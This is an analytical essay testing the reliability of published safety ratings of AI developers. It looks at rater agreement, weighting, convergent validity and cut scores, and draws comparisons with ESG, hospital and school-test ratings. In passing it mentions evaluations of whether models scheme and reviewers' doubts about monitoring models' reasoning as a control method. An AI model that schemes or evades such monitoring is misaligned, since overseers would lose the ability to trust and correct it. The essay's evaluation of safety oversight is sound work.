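In *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently marked each of ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 marks, but some of this agreement would have happened by chance. The average score was 37 out of 100, and two people who said yes at random 37% of the time would agree on about 53% of marks. The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it was 0.67, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

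That still left about 15 disputed marks per company. Many would have cancelled out in a company's total, and the researchers discussed each one until they settled it. Usually one researcher had missed a document or interpreted the indicator slightly differently. The companies then had two weeks to object. Eight contested an average of 8.75 marks each, and their scores rose by an average of 1.25 points, in an index where scores ranged from 12 to 54. This is good evidence that the marking was not unfairly harsh by the rubric's own standards, but weaker evidence that it was not too generous, since companies had no reason to point out generous marks.

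Readers can learn less about agreement from SaferAI's process. One researcher did the first scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, and another did it for governance. Stelling and colleagues say that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal", but they don't say in their account of the process how large the disagreements were at first. The two who checked the work started from a colleague's scores, which tends to produce more agreement than scoring from scratch. Having a different first scorer for governance could have made that group look better or worse than the others, although its median score of 20% is in line with their 16% to 21%.

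Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage earns 25% or 50%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, one such disagreement would change a company's overall score by about 0.4 percentage points. Three would erase Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, but it would take more than 40, all in the same direction, to bring Anthropic down to the median. Because SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every mark, an outside team could rescore the frameworks and measure how closely the two sets of grades agree.

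The Future of Life Institute discloses the least. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and it publishes neither agreement figures nor the number of reviewers per domain. If three reviewers graded each domain, the invented variances would give a domain score a standard error of about 0.47, so domain grades would be less certain than overall grades. Domains are also hard to compare when different reviewers may have graded them. Existential Safety has the lowest grades, which could be because companies do worst there or because the harshest reviewers graded it. A harsh panel in one domain wouldn't change how the companies rank in that domain, but it would lower every company's overall score.

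The reviewers' published comments give some hints. In Governance and Accountability, they "diverged" over companies that disclose little. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no one had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies still got an F. In Risk Assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the breadth of its testing, and one praised Anthropic's tests of whether models scheme or can do AI research unaided. The Future of Life Institute itself describes a tension between letting experts weight the indicators as they see fit and keeping their grades consistent.

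The Future of Life Institute could settle much of this question with little effort. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which reports a panel's ratings of commercial AI products, says that such ratings should come with agreement statistics but gives none because nobody had kept the individual raters' scores. The Institute needed its reviewers' individual grades to calculate the averages. If it still has those grades, it could publish the variance for each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

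### Would different weights change the result?

Another panel could give the same domain grades but different overall grades if it weighted the domains differently. The institute weights all six equally. Anthropic's published domain letters average (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3)/6 = 2.55, a C+. Dropping Existential Safety would raise the average to 2.80, a B-, while dropping Information Sharing, Anthropic's best domain, would lower it to 2.40, still a C+.

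Anthropic's domain letters average 2.55, below its published score of 2.66, because the institute seems to round domain scores down to a letter, as it does with overall scores. A domain score of 2.65 would then count as 2.3. All nine companies' published scores are higher than the averages of their letters, by between 0.06 and 0.31. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some published scores should be lower than the averages. The institute is not entirely consistent about rounding down, since its report gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The earlier estimate of roughly 2.9 for Anthropic without Existential Safety starts from the published 2.66. The same calculation would move OpenAI up to a C+ and leave Google DeepMind at a C.

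The order of the leading companies hardly depends on how the domains are weighted. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's. OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic in Risk Assessment, where both have a C+, but it would overtake Anthropic only if that domain made up more than half of the overall score. Meta's fourth place is less secure, because Alibaba Cloud did much better on Current Harms and would pass Meta if that domain counted for about 40%. The letter grades alone would also put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, reversing the published order.

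No set of weights can raise a company's average above its grade in its best domain, so Anthropic could get at most a B+, xAI a D, and Mistral a D-. An objection to the weights might justify moving Anthropic from a C+ to a B-, but only an objection to the domain grades themselves could justify calling xAI a good performer.

### How a hospital lost two stars

American hospital ratings show how much damage unstable weights can do. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs federal health insurance for older and poorer Americans, rates hospitals from one to five stars. In 2018 it told Rush University Medical Center in Chicago that its rating would fall from five stars to three. Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings* reports that the hospital's managers were shocked, because the data showed improvement in many areas.

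The agency had used a statistical model to set some of the weights. The model assumed that a single hidden factor explained hospitals' results within each category, such as safety, and gave the most weight to the measures that correlated most strongly with one another. In the first four releases of the ratings, the model favoured a broad measure of patient safety that covered falls, infections and other mishaps. Then the correlations changed slightly, and most of the weight moved to complications after hip and knee surgery, which affect far fewer patients.

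Relias Media's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* reports that Rush told the agency about the problem in May 2018. Rush's analysis, which McKnight's reported, found that a single measure had accounted for about 98% of a hospital's safety performance in every release. Safety made up 22% of the overall score, according to AAMC's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating Methodology for Public Release in CY 2021* (2021), so one measure would have determined about a fifth of the overall score. Dan Adelman, a professor at Chicago Booth, compared the system to a teacher who announces how much each test counts only after students have taken them all. He pointed out that a hospital could improve on every measure and still lose stars.

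The agency's response supports Rush's case, though Rush had an obvious interest in blaming the formula. The agency delayed the new ratings until the following February and changed them so that the broad safety measure dominated again, which gave Rush four stars. AAMC reported that the agency used simple averages instead of the model from 2021.

The AI raters have avoided this fault, because people choose their weights and new data cannot shift them unnoticed. SaferAI's criterion weights reflect its own judgment, but it publishes them, so a developer can recalculate its score with other weights. A developer graded by the Future of Life Institute can reweight only the six domains, because the reviewers choose the weights within each one. If the institute replaced a reviewer who cared most about outside testing with one who cared most about bug bounties, a developer's grade could change even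 if its practices stayed the same.

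## Do separate ratings of the same developers agree?

Published ratings of AI developers agree fairly well about which companies are best and worst. Anthropic comes first in the ratings by the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and xAI does poorly in all three. The ratings disagree about some of the companies in between, most clearly Google DeepMind and Meta. The agreement supports the ratings' validity, but there are few companies to compare and the raters use some of the same evidence.

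### Campbell and Fiske's test

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out in 1959 that two scores can agree because they measure the same quality or because they come from the same method. For example, people who tend to say yes to any statement will score high on both a shyness questionnaire and an anxiety questionnaire, whether or not shy people are anxious.

Campbell and Fiske therefore told researchers to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose a researcher measures shyness and anxiety, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by friends. For convergent evidence, the two measures of shyness should correlate strongly. For discriminant evidence, they should also correlate more strongly than the shyness questionnaire does with the anxiety questionnaire. If the two questionnaires correlate most strongly, the scores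 probably depend more on the questionnaire format than on the people who filled it in.

In ratings of AI developers, each rater counts as a method. Two raters' scores for the same quality should agree more closely than one rater's scores for two different qualities.

### Why ratings of corporate responsibility disagree

Investors have dealt for years with disagreement among ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading ESG raters' scores for 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99, partly because everyone agrees that they measure the chance of default.

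Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: one rater counts something that the other leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement: both raters count the same thing but assess it differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases.
- Weight: both raters count the same things but disagree about how much each one matters.

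To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weight, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. For each pair of raters, they first calculated the difference that came from categories only one of them used. They then rescored the shared categories with identical weights, so any remaining difference came from measurement. They attributed the rest to weight. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Under a second statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight still mattered little.

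Some of the measurement disagreement followed a pattern, in which a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that analysts who cover whole companies may let their general opinion of a company affect every mark. Another possible cause is that some raters won't give a good mark on an indicator if the company leaves the matching question in their questionnaire blank.

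Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found in 2022 that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about their ESG record. One plausible reason is that raters can easily agree to give a company no credit when it discloses nothing, but have more to interpret when it discloses a lot. If new laws make AI developers publish more, their ratings could diverge further even if the raters do their work as well as before.

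Tesla is a well-known case of a scope disagreement. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that the rating company MSCI put Tesla at the top of the car industry and FTSE put it at the bottom. Both called the result an ESG rating, but MSCI gave Tesla credit for the low emissions of its cars, while FTSE looked only at emissions from its factories. In May 2022 S&P removed Tesla from its S&P 500 ESG index but kept the oil company ExxonMobil. S&P's reasons included claims of racial discrimination at a Tesla factory and the company's handling of an investigation into crashes linked to its driver-assistance system.

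### Google DeepMind against Meta

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch both put Google DeepMind well ahead.

Stelling and colleagues attribute this to a difference in scope, since the other two raters consider more than written commitments, including safety research and the reports that accompany models. Meta's framework sets out in more detail how the company will model threats and monitor its systems after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted other public documents, but it later dropped them, partly because counting them favoured companies that publish a lot.

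Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute also grades safety frameworks separately, using SaferAI's indicators. If scope were the only difference, Google DeepMind's lead over Meta should disappear in that domain. But in the institute's December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind got a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+, a gap as large as the one between their overall grades. The institute's reviewers and SaferAI's researchers judged the same kind of document on the same four headings at roughly the same time, and reached different conclusions.

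Weight could account for some of this, because the institute's reviewers may not weight SaferAI's four groups of criteria equally.

| SaferAI's group of criteria | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% |

Google DeepMind would move slightly ahead of Meta if risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter. Even if the other three groups were ignored, it would lead by just seven points on SaferAI's marks, so the full letter grade probably reflects a difference in measurement as well as weighting. The reviewers may have been more forgiving of vague wording, or Google DeepMind's reputation for research may have improved their opinion of its policy, as in the rater effect.

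By the summer of 2026, the gap in this domain had narrowed to the difference between a C and a C-. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with publishing a framework that gives more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, so the change may reflect better documents more than closer agreement between raters.

### How closely the rankings match

Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the exact reverse. With no ties, it is

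1 - 6D / (n(n² - 1))

where n is the number of companies and D is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. The table gives the order in which each rating puts the five companies that the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index all cover.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | SaferAI | Transparency index, 2025 |
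|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute's summer 2026 order is the same as SaferAI's except that Google DeepMind and Meta are swapped, so D is 2 and the correlation is 1 - 12/120 = 0.9. With the December 2025 edition, D is 6 and the correlation is 0.7. The correlation rose only because Meta and xAI changed places in the institute's index. Both calculations use the same SaferAI scores, which predate SaferAI's July 2026 update.

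A correlation across only five companies is limited evidence. Of the 120 ways to order them, five have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ranking, so a random ordering would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time and 0.7 about 12% of the time. But nobody ranks these companies at random. Suppose a rater knew only that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong above Meta and xAI, and ordered each group at random. That rater's correlation with the institute's summer ranking would average 0.75, and would be at least 0.9 a third of the time. The 0.9 is therefore good evidence that both raters can tell the top three from the rest, but little evidence about whether either can rank companies within those groups.

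SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework, which excluded Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. If those four count as tied for last, the comparison covers all nine companies in the institute's index and the correlation is about 0.85. Most of the difference between the two rankings comes from xAI, which has a framework but ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the index.

### Does the safety index measure more than openness?

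Across the same five companies, the institute's summer 2026 ranking also has a correlation of 0.9 with the transparency index. Its safety grades therefore match a rating of openness as closely as they match another rating of safety. The correlation is 0.79 across the eight of the institute's nine companies that the transparency index covers.

The two indexes overlap. Wan and colleagues award points for disclosing a whistleblower policy, a bug bounty and the standing instructions a company gives its model, and the institute's indicators cover all three. But removing the whole Information Sharing domain from the institute's overall scores doesn't change the order of the eight companies, so the correlation stays at 0.79.

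The domain grades are enough for a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's test. The institute and the transparency index both rate openness, and the institute also rates safety frameworks. These are the rank correlations for the eight companies, with tied companies sharing an average rank.

| What the two ratings have in common | Ratings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different raters | Institute's Information Sharing and the transparency index | 0.75 |
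| Same rater, different qualities | Institute's Information Sharing and its Safety Frameworks | 0.99 |
| Neither | Institute's Safety Frameworks and the transparency index | 0.71 |

The first number should be the highest, but it is well below the second and barely above the third. The institute's grades for two different qualities rank the companies in almost the same order, while two raters agree less about openness. By this test, a company's grade in one of these domains reflects the institute's general view of the company more than the quality the domain is named for.

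The rubric may not be at fault. Companies that write good risk policies may really be more open, which would make the two domains match. The raters also define openness differently. DeepSeek ranks fourth of the eight in the transparency index but shares last place in Information Sharing. Wan and colleagues gave it 44% for disclosures about computing power, the third-highest mark of any company, because it published details such as the hardware and time it used for training. The institute's domain has no indicator for that. Without DeepSeek, the correlation between the two measures of openness rises from 0.75 to 0.93, although the institute's two domains still match more closely, at 0.98. Because removing one company changes the result so much, the comparison can justify suspecting the rubric but can't show that it is invalid.

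Separate ratings could also agree because some companies are more willing than others to deal with raters. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey are also the five that it ranked highest. Wan and colleagues found that companies' efforts to prepare reports and discuss them with the researchers considerably affected their transparency scores, which rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies responded to their first marks. Anthropic, however, finished first among these eight companies on the transparency index without submitting a report.

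### When raters share their evidence

Agreement between raters is weaker evidence that they measured well when one relies on another. In the ESG study, measurement accounted for only 17% of the disagreement between KLD's and MSCI's ratings, compared with an average of 56%. MSCI had bought KLD, and Berg and colleagues think the two ratings probably drew on very similar data.

The AI raters are connected as well. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain and consulted the evidence SaferAI had collected, though its own reviewers do all the grading. For its Existential Safety domain, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' technical safety research, with its own additions. The links may have been closer in earlier editions. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), an evidence sheet from July 2025, gives each company percentage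 marks on criteria that closely follow SaferAI's numbering and wording. A reviewer who graded from that sheet would have seen existing marks as well as the evidence.

Agreement between two raters is weaker evidence if one copied the other. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's practice is poor, and two raters who are each right 80% of the time both say that it is. If the raters worked independently, the chance rises to 94%. If the second rater copied the first, it rises only to 80%, the same as with one rater. If the second copied half the time, it rises to about 86%.

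Direct borrowing doesn't explain why the overall rankings agree. Removing both Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety from the institute's scores doesn't change the order of the five companies that it and SaferAI both rated, and the correlation with SaferAI is still 0.9. Shared source material is harder to rule out, because all these raters read much the same policies and technical reports, mostly written by the companies themselves. If a company exaggerated in those documents, it could mislead every rater at once, and their agreement would hide the mistake.

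### What agreement and disagreement imply

xAI is hard to defend by blaming one rubric. It ranks seventh of nine with the Future of Life Institute, scores below the median with SaferAI, and is tied for last in Stanford CRFM's transparency index. These ratings differ in scope and scoring method, so a quirk in one of them wouldn't explain all three results. A fault they share still could, such as a failure to detect good work that a company never publishes. Mistral is in a similar position. It comes last in the institute's index and third from last in the transparency index, and Stelling and colleagues note that it hadn't published the safety framework it had promised.

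Agreement between raters, like agreement within a panel, is no evidence that the grades are at the right level.

Ratings that disagree can still be useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain useful information despite the noise. They oppose forcing ESG raters to adopt one standard method because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. Averaging several ratings can help only to the extent that the raters make different mistakes.

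A disagreement between two raters has different implications for their rubrics depending on its source. If the raters differ in scope, both rubrics may be valid, and readers can choose the one that covers what they want to know. If they differ in weighting, they mostly disagree about what matters. If they differ in measurement, the problem is more serious because at least one of them must have misjudged the company.

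Google DeepMind's results probably involve all three. Its low mark from SaferAI and its better grades elsewhere are consistent with a company that does a lot of safety research and testing but commits to little in writing. That would be a weakness even with the higher grades. However, the gap between the letter grades for Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks in December 2025 suggests a fault in at least one of the ratings. The institute could help locate that fault by asking its reviewers to grade each of the four indicators separately and comparing those grades with SaferAI's published reasons.

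## Is the standard higher than any developer could meet?

A rubric can rank developers correctly and still grade all of them too harshly. Someone who thinks Anthropic deserves better than a C+ may accept the ranking and object only to the cut scores, which separate one grade from the next. Arguing that Google DeepMind belongs above OpenAI, however, disputes the ranking.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies against a fixed standard, so in principle all nine could get an A or all could fail. On a curve, Anthropic would get an A for doing best of the nine, even if all nine were careless about safety. A fixed standard is therefore more useful for judging safety, but somebody has to decide where to set it.

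### How testing bodies choose a pass mark

In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie describe the usual procedure for school tests. Policymakers choose the levels, such as basic, proficient and advanced, and teachers describe what a pupil at each level should be able to do. A panel of 10 to 15 judges turns the descriptions into provisional cut scores. Policymakers may then adjust these, for example because they consider wrongly failing a pupil worse than wrongly passing one. After the first results come in, policymakers check whether the levels look reasonable. One warning sign is that even outstanding pupils miss the top level. Zieky and Perie stress that there is no "true" cut score that even a perfect panel could find.

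Many panels use the Angoff method, which dates from 1971. *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006) reviews it critically. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. Adding up a judge's estimates gives the score that judge expects the borderline candidate to get. The average of these totals across all the judges becomes the cut score. Here is an invented example with three judges and a three-question mathematics test.

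| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two fractions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Solve an equation | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Prove a result in geometry | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expected score | 2.10 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.80 |

The cut score is 1.8, so a pupil needs two right answers to pass. If the average estimate for each question were 0.1 higher, the cut score would be 2.1 and a pupil would have to get every question right.

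A panel could do the same for SaferAI's rubric by estimating what mark a barely acceptable company would get on each of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues regard a low score as a sign that a framework describes inadequate risk management, but they don't say what score would be adequate, so a reader who sees Anthropic's 34% as a fail is using a pass mark from school exams.

### The dispute over "Proficient"

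People have long argued over the cut scores for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils. Its governing board began setting three levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, in 1990. Most pupils fall below Proficient. In 2011, only 35% of eighth graders, who are about 13 years old, reached it in mathematics and 34% in reading, according to the National Academies' *Validity of the Achievement Levels* (2017).

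The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) called the board's version of the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed" for three reasons. So few pupils reached Advanced that the results weren't believable, given how many did well in advanced courses. Judges set higher cut scores on questions with written answers than on multiple-choice ones, so the standard depended on the mix of questions. Judges were bad at estimating a borderline pupil's chances of answering correctly. Errors such as rounding 0.95 up to 1 add up over a whole test, and they do the most damage at the Advanced level, where most of the estimates are high.

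The board itself rejected one set of results. In the 1996 science tests, the judges' cut scores left almost no pupils at the Advanced level, and the eighth-grade judges said they were dissatisfied with the process. A committee of the board recommended changing seven of the nine cut scores to give more reasonable percentages at each level. The changes moved as many as 40 of a grade's roughly 190 questions from one level to another. Science educators then wrote new descriptions to fit the new cut scores, describing what pupils at each level could do rather than what they should be able to do. If a rater lowered the boundary for an A until Anthropic got one, the A would likewise mean only that a developer was as good as Anthropic.

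The board's defenders replied that standards are a matter of policy. Education Week (1993) quoted Mark Musick, who was chairing the board by 1998, as saying that setting them was not "a scientific search for 'truth.'" The National Research Council agreed that true levels do not exist, and admitted that it knew of no proven alternative to the board's method. *Research Council Pledges Help in Setting NAEP Levels* (Hoff, 1998) reported that board members were frustrated that the council had told them so little about what to do instead. Critics who call AI safety grades too low are open to the same complaint if they don't describe what a better grade should require.

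Even if no cut score is true, comparing one with other evidence can help show whether it is reasonable. The National Academies reasoned that if only small percentages of pupils abroad could reach NAEP's levels, the board had set them unreasonably high. Pupils abroad don't take NAEP, so researchers linked its scale to an international mathematics test's and estimated how those pupils would have done in 2003. About 77% of eighth graders in Singapore and 62% in Japan would have reached Proficient, compared with 29% in the United States.

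Other comparisons made the standard look severe. In 2013, 26 of 51 state-level school systems set their own "proficient" mark in fourth-grade reading below NAEP's Basic. The board's college-readiness benchmark for twelfth graders equals the Proficient cut score in reading but is 13 points lower on the 300-point mathematics scale.

The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2017) advised the board to keep the cut scores for the time being and improve the descriptions of what they mean, partly because new cut scores would have made it harder to follow trends that went back 24 years. Proficient was never supposed to mean that a pupil is working at the normal level for their grade, though many readers take it that way. The National Academies suggested that the obvious question about a proficient pupil is "for what?" A C+ for safety is similarly ambiguous, because a reader may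 take it to mean that a company is slightly above average or that it is unfit to build the next generation of models.

### The car that nobody could build

The comparison with Singapore tests whether anyone has met the standard, since a standard that someone has met can't be impossible to meet.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that crashes new cars and rates them, published its first results in 1997. It tested seven small cars and gave each up to four stars for protecting the people inside. The best, the Ford Fiesta, got three, and the Rover 100 got one, according to The AA's *Euro NCAP Crash Tests*. Manufacturers said no car could ever get four stars. They claimed cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017).

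Five months later the Volvo S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars in its group to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). The European Commission describes a steady stream of cars reaching that level from July 1997 onwards. Four-star cars eventually became so common that Euro NCAP changed its scoring.

The S40 disproved the claim that no car could get four stars, but it was a family car and the first seven were much smaller. A maker of small cars could still have argued that no car that size could get four stars. An existence test is weaker the more the one that succeeded differs from the ones that failed. Singapore's results have the same limitation, because they show that 13-year-olds can reach Proficient but not that an American school could get most of its pupils there with the money and teachers it has.

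### SaferAI's peer ceiling

No AI developer has earned an A from the Future of Life Institute or come close to full marks from SaferAI, so none has shown that the standard can be met, as the S40 did for crash tests. But different companies do well on different criteria, so Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. They call this score, which was 54%, the peer ceiling. If one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 80%, each would average 40%, but the peer ceiling would be 80%.

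The table's last column divides the distance from the median to the peer ceiling by the distance from the median to 100%. It shows roughly how much of what a typical company lacks can be found in another company's framework.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Part of the shortfall that peers have made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 69% |
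| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 42% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 37% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 27% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% | 44% |

If a developer fails an indicator that a comparable developer meets, the failure suggests a problem with the first developer's practice. If every developer fails it, the marks alone can't show whether the standard is impossible to meet or the whole industry is neglecting something.

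The first part of the rule covers most of the shortfall in governance. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for having a management committee on AI risk, while nine of the twelve companies scored zero. On internal audits, Microsoft scored 50% and seven companies scored zero. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so it is hard to argue that AI companies couldn't have them too.

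In risk analysis, by contrast, most of the marks that companies miss are ones that no company has earned. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies aren't using good governance practices that already exist, whereas good practices for risk analysis may not exist yet. For example, the rubric asks companies to state how much risk they will accept, in terms that outsiders can check, and all twelve scored below 25% on that. Airlines can use decades of accident data to estimate how often an engine will fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often a new AI model will help someone make a weapon.

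If the 54% ceiling counted as full marks, Anthropic's 34% would become 63%, but the median company's 18% would become only 33%. An impossibly high standard may therefore explain part of Anthropic's shortfall, but it is a weak explanation for the typical company's.

### Reasons to distrust the ceiling

The peer ceiling may be too high, partly because the graders' most generous mistakes can set it. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25% on a criterion, and a grader wrongly gives 50% one time in ten. There is a 72% chance that at least one company gets 50%, which then becomes the ceiling. SaferAI's second round of checking should have caught some of these errors. Raters could also reduce the problem by treating a mark as achievable only if at least two companies reach it.

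One company may not be able to adopt all the best practices, either. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% on board oversight because its board or a risk committee makes the final decisions. Anthropic earned marks for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decisions together with the chief executive. One company could not do both, but it could let executives decide and give a board committee the power to reverse their decisions, an arrangement that also earned OpenAI 90%. Other conflicts between practices may be unavoidable. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a practice that works at one company might not work at another.

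A more serious weakness is that companies earned the highest marks for promises. Unlike the S40, which got its stars by protecting dummies in a crash, G42 got its 90% for describing a committee in a document. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which makes it less surprising that the framework has what SaferAI looks for. G42's marks are decent evidence that a company can write these commitments down, but weaker evidence that a leading developer could keep them while racing its competitors.

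The ceiling may also be too low, because a whole industry can neglect something feasible. Euro NCAP's early tests covered pedestrian protection, and no car scored more than two points. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* takes this as a sign that manufacturers weren't designing cars with pedestrians in mind. Some of the universal failures in SaferAI's ratings look similar. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, although that promise requires no new science. None scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. That commitment is hard to call impossible, because Stelling and colleagues note that an earlier version of OpenAI's framework included a team, or at least a "dedicated workstream", for this work.

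Universal failure is stronger evidence that a standard is infeasible when companies are keen to meet it. Suppose twelve companies independently decide whether to adopt a feasible practice. If each has a 25% chance of adopting it, all twelve will skip it only about 3% of the time, so universal failure would strongly suggest that the practice isn't feasible. If each has a 5% chance, because the practice is expensive and customers don't care about it, all twelve will skip it 54% of the time. Companies also copy one another, which makes it more likely still that they will all skip it.

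Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and say that the low scores reflect how new AI risk management is. That is a fair reason not to expect an ordinary competent company to score 100%, but the criteria still matter. They draw on the nuclear and aviation industries, which have shown that companies can adopt practices that don't depend on the technology, such as independent audits. Those industries learned much of what they know from accidents. If an AI accident could be irreversible, developers may need to meet a high standard earlier in their history than airlines did, even though this is harder for them.

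### No company above a D+

The Existential Safety domain of the Future of Life Institute's index is the hardest case. The best grade in the institute's table is a D+, and six companies have an F, but the accompanying text says that no company scored above a C-. Rounding down could explain the difference, since a score of 1.6 is closest to a C- but rounds down to a D+. Either way, no company did well, and these grades are the basis for one of the institute's most alarming findings, that companies have no credible plan for controlling the systems they are trying to build.

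One interpretation is that no developer could have earned a good grade. Researchers don't yet know how to guarantee control of a system more capable than its makers, and the reviewers doubted the main methods companies rely on. One argued that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". Others criticised reliance on alignment, which means training models to act as people intend, and on monitoring models' written reasoning. A company can't earn a high grade by applying existing methods well if the reviewer thinks none of them would work. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

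Alternatively, the companies may be neglecting things they could do now. The domain has four indicators: a company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on models it uses internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to publish a detailed strategy or to give outsiders money or access to models. Yet the Future of Life Institute reports that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because of their research record and support for outside researchers.

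The rule therefore supports different conclusions about different parts of the scale. The six companies with an F could do more of what earned the leaders a D+, so the gap between an F and a D+ mostly reflects practice. Size and money may explain some of it, particularly for the smaller companies. The reason for the gap between a D+ and an A is still unknown, because no company has scored above a D+. Both interpretations could be true if a company that tried harder could earn a C but no company could earn an A.

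Even if an A is impossible today, the D+ isn't necessarily wrong. An engineer who can't show that a bridge will hold isn't allowed to open it just because nobody else could show it either. The Future of Life Institute says that the domain examines companies' "preparedness", and a company can be badly prepared through no fault of its own. The D+ could therefore be an accurate grade for preparedness, even though it would be too harsh a grade for effort if the company were already doing everything it could. Some people would add that a company that can't make a system safe is at fault for continuing to build it, but that raises questions about values, including whether a promise to pause unilaterally deserves credit.

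To narrow the disagreement, the institute could publish separate grades for the four indicators, so that outsiders could calculate a peer ceiling for the domain. One company might deserve a B for its research and another a B for its internal controls, and the domain grades would hide both. The institute could also ask its reviewers to describe a developer that would earn a C using only today's methods, much as an Angoff judge imagines a borderline pupil. If the reviewers couldn't describe one, the low grades would mainly reflect the state of the science. Otherwise, each company could see which parts of the description it had chosen not to meet.

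## Does a low grade show poor practice or only poor disclosure?

A developer can get a low grade because it manages risk badly, or because it manages risk well but publishes little about it. The Future of Life Institute admits it is hard to "distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation", since companies control what they disclose. It chose indicators on which it could see real differences between companies, but a reviewer who finds no evidence still has to decide what grade to give.

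The institute uses its survey to fill some of the gaps. Nearly half of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing, and others cover outside testing and companies' internal use of models. In 2026 Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't reply. xAI had answered in every earlier edition, and Mistral was new to the index.

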